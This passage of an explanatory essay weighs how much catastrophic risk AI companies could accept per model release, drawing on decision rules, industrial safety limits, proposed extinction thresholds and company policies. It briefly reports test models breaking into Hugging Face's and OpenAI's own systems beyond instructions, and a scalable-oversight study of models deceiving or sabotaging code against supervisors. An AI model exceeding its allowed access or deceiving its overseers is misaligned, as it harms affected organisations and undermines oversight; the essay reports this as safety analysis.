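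The company could instead treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. If every value between one in a million and one in a hundred is equally likely, the average risk is about 0.5%, and the limited release has the highest expected gain. But the company could just as reasonably give equal weight to each tenfold step in the range, since it doesn't know the order of magnitude. The average risk is then about 0.11%, and releasing the model now has the highest expected gain. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary", and here two neutral ways of applying it lead to different decisions.

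The rules' recommendations differ much less if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If that loss is valued at $80 quadrillion, even the limited release has an expected loss of about $80 trillion at the upper end of the probability range. Maximin, minimax regret and both averages favour withholding the model, while maximax still favours delaying the release by three months. Maximin favours withholding as long as the upper end is above 1 in 200,000.

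For this kind of catastrophe, the highest plausible probability matters more than which cautious rule the company follows. Maximin in effect treats that probability as the true one. A company that follows maximin can therefore get the answer it wants by lowering its highest estimate, and a critic can do the same by raising it.

### When maximin makes sense

No rule for such cases has won general agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it "far from clear" how to decide most rationally when information is missing and the stakes are high. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein rejects the usual objection that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it when people have no probabilities, because he thinks the objection depends on their knowing that the worst case is unlikely.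 He accepts that the objection can have force when they know that every probability in the range is small.

The philosopher John Rawls recommended maximin only when people cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an outcome they could hardly accept by choosing anything else. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose the second, since an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

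Sunstein's main objection is that people rarely care as little about the gains as Rawls's condition requires. He writes that removing all the worst-case scenarios associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. This objection is strong against giving up AI altogether, but weaker against holding back one flagship model for three months, which costs $25 billion in the table, or about $3 for each person on Earth. Rawls's condition is much closer to being met when safe models already provide most of the benefit.

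Sunstein (2006) also proposes a milder rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which is to take precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons is that people do not always appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and another is that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Both reasons support expected-risk reasoning, since they identify errors that a careful calculation would correct. Only his third reason, the difference between risk and uncertainty, goes beyond it.

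For irreversible harm, his *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent the harm later. A limited release through the company's own servers is such an option, because the company can still shut off access. In the table, it costs $60 billion in lost benefits if the model turns out to be safe.

### Would this forbid every technology?

People can imagine almost any invention leading to disaster, so a rule against every possible catastrophe would forbid almost all inventions, as well as doing nothing. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including inaction, creates some risk. For example, someone who wanted an AI model released at once could argue that delay is risky too, because the model might discover the vaccine that stops the next pandemic. Weitzman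 raised the same worry about his own theorem, asking whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally.

Cost is a problem too. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities ranging from 1% to 90%. If it spends whatever is needed to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a severe hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

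Gardiner answers that the rule covers only credible threats. Weitzman separates credible threats from remote ones by asking how much people know about them. He worries less about genetically modified crops because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the modified crops are unlikely to outcompete wild plants, and less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit. Neither reassurance applies to an AI model with abilities that no earlier system had.

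People can still misjudge what is credible. Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster used maximin to argue about nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date, and some of the lost benefits would have gone to very poor people who needed cheap food.

Restricting the rule to credible threats also brings back a probability cutoff because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged its probability. The company can avoid the worst of the splitting problem by judging the total chance of ruin from a release instead of each route separately, but it still has to choose a cutoff.

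Even the sceptical superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so the danger from AI as a whole is credible, but that doesn't make every release dangerous. A company has no reason to use maximin for a small model that summarises emails and is far from having any dangerous ability. It has more reason to use it for a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, or one that its developers have struggled to contain. Sunstein doubts maximin as a general rule, but he still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if that means taking too many precautions.

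## What risk do other dangerous industries accept, and what figures have been proposed for AI?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical transport also deal with disasters too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting past cases, yet many have set numerical limits. The table gives some of these limits, most as reported by Koessler and colleagues. Each limit has its own unit, so none can be applied directly to AI.

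| What the limit covers | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in 1 billion | – | per flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | per plant-year |
| Death of a worker in a hazardous industry | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | per year |
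| 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | per year |
| 1,000 deaths at a fixed installation or in a tunnel (Switzerland) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | per year |

The aviation limit comes from American guidance issued in 1988. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly this limit would have one such failure about every 20 years.

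No manufacturer could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by test flights alone. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts they can test. Suppose a plane can land with either of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. The calculation no longer holds if one fault, such as a loss of shared power, can disable both systems.

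### Where the limits for one person come from

The British limits grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear plants was tolerable. He thought that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public did not yet have enough information to form an opinion.

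HSE set the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because that was roughly the risk that high-risk groups already faced, according to the safety consultancy Risktec. The usual upper limit for the public is ten times stricter.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that many use the same figure of one in a million a year for an individual. If they did copy it, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*, by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, recommends a stricter limit of 3 in 10 million for people who have not chosen to take the risk.

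### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two limits, many regulators require companies to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule began with a British law of 1974. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, traces the division of risk into three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power.

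Suppose a measure would prevent 100 expected deaths, worth $1 billion at $10 million a life. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires the company to adopt it if it costs less than $1 billion. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeds three times the benefit, ALARP requires the company to pay up to $3 billion.

Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say the rule is vague and can lead to harmful caution and stifle innovation. Money spent at $30 million per death prevented might have saved three times as many people elsewhere. But the rule puts the burden on the company, which must reduce risk below the limit if a cheap improvement is available.

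An AI company would still need an estimate of the risk to apply ALARP. For example, a filter that halves the risk prevents 100 expected deaths if the release would otherwise cause 200, but only one if it would otherwise cause two.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people could die together. If 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk, the danger could come from small accidents that each kill one person, or from a single explosion that kills them all. Many regulators therefore also limit "societal risk".

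They usually draw this limit as a line on a graph called an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes go up in powers of ten. A company plots a curve for the accidents its plant might have, and the curve must stay below the line at every point.

The slope of the line determines how much worse a large accident is considered to be than several small ones. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill ten each. The Dutch nuclear limit is steeper, because the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a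 billion for 1,000.

Regulators disagree far more about the acceptable risk of large accidents than about the acceptable risk to one person. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may arise because the limits cover different amounts of activity, since a limit for one tunnel can be stricter than a limit for a large volume of traffic.

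The limits apply to AI disasters of this size without extrapolation. In the hypothetical power-grid example, a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing, within a year, to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. This probability equals the British limit for transporting dangerous substances and is 100,000 times the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable under the Swiss limit.

The British limit has to be extrapolated to cover larger disasters. If it is lowered in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would be one in a million per year. The biologists and biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by about 1.2 percentage points, which is about 12,000 times that limit. Their estimate covers all language models together.

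### From 1,000 deaths to eight billion

A limit on the risk of human extinction can be based on either kind of standard. Under the limit for individuals, each person may face a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. An AI system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would meet this standard, but it would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Under the limit for large accidents, the British figure is 10⁻⁴ a year for 1,000 deaths. Extinction would kill eight million times as many people, and dividing by that factor gives a limit of about 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 80 billion a year. This is 80,000 times stricter than the limit for individuals. The table applies the same calculation to several starting points, and also shows the results if the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, as in the Dutch rule.

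| Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths | Limit for extinction, in proportion to deaths | Limit for extinction, with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (UK, unacceptable above) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ (UK, acceptable below) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ (Switzerland and the Netherlands, unacceptable above) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10⁻¹¹ (Switzerland, acceptable below) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |

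The limit for individuals is too loose to use alone because regulators relied on a separate limit to cover mass death. It is still defensible for an activity with very large benefits. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs each person $10, so the standard is about right for a model that brings the average person on Earth $10 of benefit a year. The break-even probability for the invented flagship model, 1 in 800,000, is close to one in a million for the same reason.

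The extended British line has the opposite fault, because it ignores how useful an activity is. It allows 0.1 expected deaths a year from accidents of any given size. At $10 million a life, that is $1 million of expected harm a year, so the rule would forbid a model worth $100 billion a year if its expected harm were $2 million a year. The line was drawn for the transport of chemicals by road and rail. If a model's benefits were a million times as large as those of that transport, keeping the same ratio of benefit to risk would raise the limit on the annual probability of an accident that kills everyone from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

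Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths also has a reason to set the limit below the Dutch line. The Dutch rule already gives large accidents more weight than their death toll alone would, but it didn't need to account for how much worse the last million deaths in an extinction would be than the first. A tunnel safety standard can't settle whether the right figure is nearer 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²³, because that depends on the value of AI's benefits and of future generations.

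### Risks that nature already imposes

AI risk could also be compared with the natural risk of human extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If the natural risk was constant over that time, the 3/n rule puts it below about 1 in 100,000 a year, though survival bias weakens this evidence, as it did the collider report. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a rate nearer one in a million a year. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their rate may well be lower. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years.

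Under the individual standard of one in a million, AI could add about as much extinction risk each year as a typical mammal species faces from all natural causes. Under the extended British line, it could add about one eight-hundredth of the risk from giant asteroids.

A natural risk is not acceptable merely because it exists. People never chose to live with the risk of asteroid impacts, and governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids. The expected harm a model release adds is the same however large the natural risk is. Comparison with natural risks is most useful for judging the lowest proposed limits. It shows that a limit of 10⁻²³ would hold AI to a standard trillions of times stricter than anything else in people's lives.

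### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, bases his limit for AI risk on nuclear power. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he reasoned that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

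Russell's figures concern AI as a whole, and his multiples imply a current extinction risk of between 0.01% and 1% a year. The interview also lists company leaders' estimates of 10% to 25%, without a time period. A 10% risk spread over ten years would be about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

Accounts of Russell's figure for meltdowns differ. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports it as one in a million a year, ten times the one in 10 million in the other version. It gives the same limit for extinction, one in 100 million, and compares that limit to the risk from an asteroid. Both versions rely on judgement to get from the meltdown figure to the extinction limit. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people, extinction would be two million times as bad. Lowering the one in 10 million figure in proportion would give a limit of one in 20 trillion,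 and Russell's limit is 200,000 times higher than that.

Russell's limit is still much stricter than a cost-benefit test would be. A yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year, valued at $800 million, and the benefits of all the world's AI are surely greater. But Russell believes that researchers can build a safe superintelligence by a "long, narrow, difficult" technical path that companies are not following, so people don't have to choose between dangerous AI and none. If he is right, a cost-benefit test should credit the dangerous route only with bringing the benefits sooner. If the safe path turns out not to work, his limit would mean giving up nearly everything that superintelligence could offer.

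Russell wants developers to show that the risk is below the limit before they deploy a system. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he also asked governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, so the limit on extinction risk would be one of several.

### Two per cent

At the other extreme, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, that his "Faust parameter" "might be as high as 0.02". He defined this parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everybody learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

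If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths. The 2% figure reflects how much Aaronson wants to know the answers, and he does not derive it from anything. Elsewhere in the post, he cites curiosity and wonder as a central reason for wanting language models to exist. He also distrusts confident opposition to new technology. He thinks the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were saving the world, but pushed it towards fossil fuels and a worse climate.

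One commenter replied that no one could reasonably put the probability of AI doom below 30%, so Aaronson should oppose the technology by his own parameter. Aaronson had declined in the post to endorse any detailed prediction about AI, utopian or dystopian. Someone can therefore share his parameter and still disagree with him about whether to oppose AI.

The 2% figure is the risk accepted in exchange for all the answers together, so it is little guide to how much risk is acceptable for a single release. Aaronson's examples of what a future model might do include proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and finding the true quantum theory of gravity. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for all such answers should accept only a small part of that risk for any one of them.

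This also explains why Aaronson can accept a higher risk than the 1% that Häggström's taxi passengers refuse, since they would save only five minutes. His figure is roughly similar to the 4.9% that Jones calculated for a permanent jump to 10% economic growth, another very large benefit from AI as a whole.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the risk before anyone argues about the limit. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of an artificial superintelligence. The name refers to the story that Arthur Compton set a limit on the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

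The story is weak support for a constant, and the paper itself calls it apocryphal. The paper gives Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, ten times the three in a million in Pearl Buck's 1959 article. A news report on Tegmark's proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives Compton's figure as one in three million.

Tegmark and his students also studied a plan in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. To see how often supervision fails, they had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit the other, such as a debate before a judge or a search for sabotaged computer code. They gave the models chess-style ratings, then calculated how well the best chain of supervisors would do against an AI rated 400 points above the first supervisor. In chess, a player with a 400-point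 lead can expect to score about 91% of the points.

Supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and 9.4% in a war game. A judge guessing at random in the debate game would be right half the time. These success rates come from simple games played by models instructed to deceive, so they are not estimates of the probability of keeping control of a real system. The paper presents them as a first step and suggests repeating the work in realistic settings. It also includes a formula for a risk that recurs at regular intervals.

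According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark's own calculations put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. Every limit proposed so far would rule out such a system. Tegmark said it is "not enough" for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hopes that if several companies calculated the Compton constant in an agreed way, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

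### The case for setting a limit

Koessler and colleagues ask whether companies and regulators should use risk thresholds at all, but do not propose a number. Their main reason for using them is that a risk threshold directly concerns harm to society, whereas a limit on computation or ability may apply to a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

A common unit also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Suppose its safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly cyberattack and a 1 in a million chance of an equally deadly chemical attack. The company would probably do more good by spending its next dollar on preventing cyberattacks, but it might never notice this if it looked only at two separate lists of abilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could learn this by estimating the risks, even without a threshold.

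If a threshold is set in advance, executives are more likely to act on a risk estimate instead of deciding afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to meet the threshold, whereas a rule that requires a particular filter may be out of date within a year.

The main objection is that risk estimates are still unreliable, partly because neither companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and about weak points in a country's defences.

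Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among different assessors to counter the temptation to underestimate risk. One would judge how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, another how much it helps acquire the materials, and others how much it helps produce and release the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily steer the total towards a convenient answer, but dependencies between the steps may go unnoticed.

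Others object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues partly agree and want regulators to specify which harms count. Regulators might include attacks that people carry out with a model but exclude harm to workers it displaces. Finally, people disagree about the value of a life, of future generations and of caution. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the debate early, since companies already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

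### Choosing the number

A risk limit is clear only if it specifies which hazards it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (flying debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which permits about the same total risk. Likewise, an AI limit for biological attacks alone should be lower than one for every kind of catastrophe.

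The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, and the limit would not count the resulting deaths.

Koessler and colleagues see three trade-offs, one of which is between harms and benefits. Shipping regulators used aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation's benefit to society per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would miss much of AI's benefit, since a scientific discovery may help millions of people who never pay the company that made the model.

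Regulators also have to decide how much weight to give the cost of safety. They can set a higher limit where safety is expensive, or they can set two limits and require risks between them to be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under the second approach, a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

A stricter limit lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more safe ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety where the harm would be severe and irreversible. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends such margins. If the true limit were one in a million and estimates were often ten times too low, a company could aim for one in ten million. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of 1,000, a margin large enough to be safe would also rule out many harmless models.

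### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Because of these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether plants need new protective measures.

The method has three steps, which an invented example can illustrate. First, a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people. It then builds a model of how such an attack would happen. Suppose it expects one group a year to try, and thinks that a group has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The last step is to find the level of ability at which the limit is reached:

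1 × 0.1 × s = 1/100,000, so s = 1/10,000,

where s is how much the model's help adds to a group's chance of success. The company sets its capability threshold at the test results that indicate help of this size. If better safeguards cut the 10% to 1%, the model could be ten times as helpful to an attacker before it reached the same risk.

The company would then rely mainly on tests of the model's abilities, but the risk estimate could still directly affect a release decision. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might, for example, have to run more tests, tell its board or ask a regulator for permission.

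The weakness of this advice is that it leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Koessler and colleagues allow a company to keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own estimates if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to doubt the estimate. Any company with a valuable model could give both reasons. If it had published its limit and its estimate, it would at least have to override them publicly.

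Other experts are split on how binding a limit should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 and scored their agreement from −2 to 2. Using risk thresholds to inform release decisions scored 1.22. A strict rule against releasing any model above the threshold scored 0, mainly because respondents distrusted the estimates. They supported an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") region between two limits (0.90). They mildly favoured basing AI limits on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that those limits may not apply to AI (0.82). The questionnaire did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

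### The industry's reply

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, gives much the same reason for not using risk thresholds yet. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says they provide "the most direct link between risk and societal impact" but are hard to put into practice. Aviation regulators have plenty of data and understand how planes fail, but AI developers have no comparable history, their systems may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how society responds. The Forum therefore prefers capability thresholds for now, and expects risk thresholds to become a better foundation if reliable ways to estimate risk appear.

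It also mentions a compromise that Meta has adopted. A company names the outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether the model would make that possible. This ties the tests to specific disasters without requiring the company to estimate how likely they are.

The comparison with aviation supports the Forum's caution. Aircraft engineers can reach a risk of one in a billion because they know that a plane's backup systems rarely fail together. An AI company that combines a filter, a monitor and a well-trained model can't assume the same of its safeguards, because one clever prompt might defeat all three.

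But the Forum's argument is about measuring risk, and a company can decide how much risk it would accept without measuring how much its models pose. The break-even probability depends on the benefits and on the loss from a catastrophe, not on how likely the catastrophe is. A company that would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe needs much weaker safeguards than one that would accept one in a million, and a company could tell the public now which level it is aiming for.

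## Should risk be counted per release, per year or relative to rivals?

A risk that seems acceptable for one release can add up to a very large one if every company takes it with every new model. If each of n releases independently carries a probability p of catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's 2%, which was meant for AI as a whole, to each model separately. If OpenAI may take that risk with GPT-5, it may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and so may the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. At 2% per release, the cumulative risk of catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th release.

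Thirty-five releases would not take long. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a frontier model from Google on 30 September, and four weeks later *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented another as Google's strongest. Anthropic has gone from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 since June. If five companies each released six flagship models a year, there would be 30 releases a year. At 2% per release, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 45% in the first year and pass 50% after 14 months.

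### Dividing a risk budget

The same formula can turn a limit on total risk into a limit for each release. When the risks are small, P is approximately np. If people will accept a total risk of R, each release may therefore carry about

p = R/n.

The table applies this to limits from earlier sections, assuming 30 releases a year. It spreads the last two limits, which cover AI as a whole, over ten years.

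| Limit on total risk of extinction | Releases covered | Limit for each release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million a year (Russell) | 30 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 1 in 1 million a year (the usual limit for one person's risk of death) | 30 | 1 in 30 million |
| 2% in all (Aaronson) | 300 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 4.9% in all (Jones, γ = 2) | 300 | About 1 in 6,000 |

The way risk adds up across releases is a problem for a fixed limit but not for a cost-benefit test, because benefits add up too. The hypothetical flagship model was worth $100 billion more than existing models and had a break-even probability of 1 in 800,000. Thirty such models would be worth $3 trillion and could justify a total risk of about 1 in 27,000. This calculation holds only if each company counts just the improvement over models already on sale, so that no benefit is counted twice.

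Giving each release an equal share of the risk budget is simple but wasteful, since a very useful model deserves more of the budget than a nearly useless one. It also rewards companies for splitting one upgrade into six releases, which would give them six times the allowance. A yearly limit for each company removes that incentive and also covers the risk from older models that people still use.

Even a yearly limit lets risk build up over a long period. At 1% a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe passes 50% after 69 years. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the cumulative probability would never exceed 2%.

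### When the risks overlap

The formula assumes that each release carries an independent risk, but successive models often share training methods and safeguards. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. A prompt that defeats a shared filter might work on several models. Different companies can also have similar problems. eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

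Suppose there is a 50% chance that the companies' methods are sound and no release will cause an existential catastrophe, and a 50% chance that they are flawed and every release carries a 4% risk. The average risk per release is 2%, but the chance of a catastrophe within 35 releases is 38%, compared with 51% if each release carried an independent 2% risk.

Overlap matters less for disasters that can happen more than once. Thirty-five releases with a 2% risk each mean 0.7 expected catastrophes, whether or not the models share a flaw. If they do share one, the catastrophes are more likely to cluster, unless companies withdraw the other models after the first.

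Each release without a catastrophe also lowers the estimate. After 35 such releases, the probability that the methods are flawed would fall from 50% to 19%, and the risk from the next release from 2% to about 0.8%. This is valid only if the 36th model resembles the first 35. If it is the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the earlier releases provide very little evidence about its risk. Häggström thinks AI has not yet caused a society-scale disaster mostly because the models have not been capable enough to seriously challenge the companies' testing procedures.

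If risk grows with ability, the newest models will account for most of it. Suppose the first release carries a risk of 1 in 1 million and each later one carries twice the risk of the one before. The total after ten releases is about 1 in 1,000, and half of it comes from the tenth. An equal split of that total would allow each release about 1 in 10,000. The first seven releases would stay within that limit, and the last three would exceed it.

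### Risk inside the company

A budget for releases also leaves out the risk from models that a company uses only in-house. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. If in-house use accounted for half of a total risk limit of 1 in a million a year, the 30 releases would have to share the other half, at 1 in 60 million each.

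The companies' rules cover this risk unevenly. Google DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level only before external deployment. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use.

Anthropic's approach is closer to counting risk per year than per release. It publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a dangerous internal model appears between reports, the company has 30 days from recognising the danger to publish an analysis.

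### The choice of baseline

Companies often measure a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), explains that this is usually easier than estimating total (absolute) risk. For example, testers can compare how far novices get with and without a model, even if they don't know how many terrorists will try to use it.

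The same release can look dangerous or nearly harmless depending on the baseline. Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people to 0.2%, and attackers always use the most helpful model available. The figures in the table are invented.

| Baseline: the best model attackers could otherwise use | Yearly chance without the release | Risk the release adds | Added expected deaths a year |
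|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Last year's best model | 0.15% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| The company's own previous model | 0.19% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| A rival's model released last month | 0.199% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A company deciding whether to release a model should measure the risks against the world without the release, which here still contains the rival's model. But it must then measure the benefits against that world too. A rival's model that is nearly as dangerous is probably nearly as useful, so the company cannot fairly measure risks against a world with the rival's model and benefits against a world without AI.

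The comparison also holds only while the rival's model stays available in its current form. If the rival strengthened its filters, attackers would turn to the new model, whose marginal risk could then rise tenfold or more.

Comparing each release only with the latest rival can hide a rise in total risk. If every release increased the risk by 10% over the latest rival, each increase might look minor, but after 30 releases the risk would be about 17 times as high. A baseline fixed to a date would show the full increase. Anthropic uses such a baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, giving a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example.

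### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can each take rivals' weaker safeguards into account under their current policies. OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains its provision.

| Company | What it may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reduce its required safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection | Rigorously confirm the facts; judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase; announce the change; remain more protective than the rival and share information to show it |
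| Google DeepMind | Treat the added risk of misuse as probably low if similar public models have few safeguards; accept security that matches what others apply to similar models | No separate conditions for comparisons with rivals |
| Anthropic | Justify going ahead partly by how little risk its own models add, even if the industry's total risk is high | Publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation; acknowledge significant absolute risks |

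If marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which gives the trust something close to a veto.

OpenAI's reviewers also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever they judge whether safeguards are enough. The conditions in the table apply to the separate clause on lowering the required safeguards, so rivals' models could influence an ordinary review without any public announcement.

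These clauses are fairly recent. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no such clause in their first frameworks. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared.

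Williams and colleagues found similar ideas in the policies that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had in October 2025. Under Meta's policy, a model counted as critical only if a particular disaster "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because attackers could use the other one.

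Anthropic has also made two commitments that can require more caution with "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall protection, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies if a rival has caught up and can't make a strong safety argument.

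### Holding back alone

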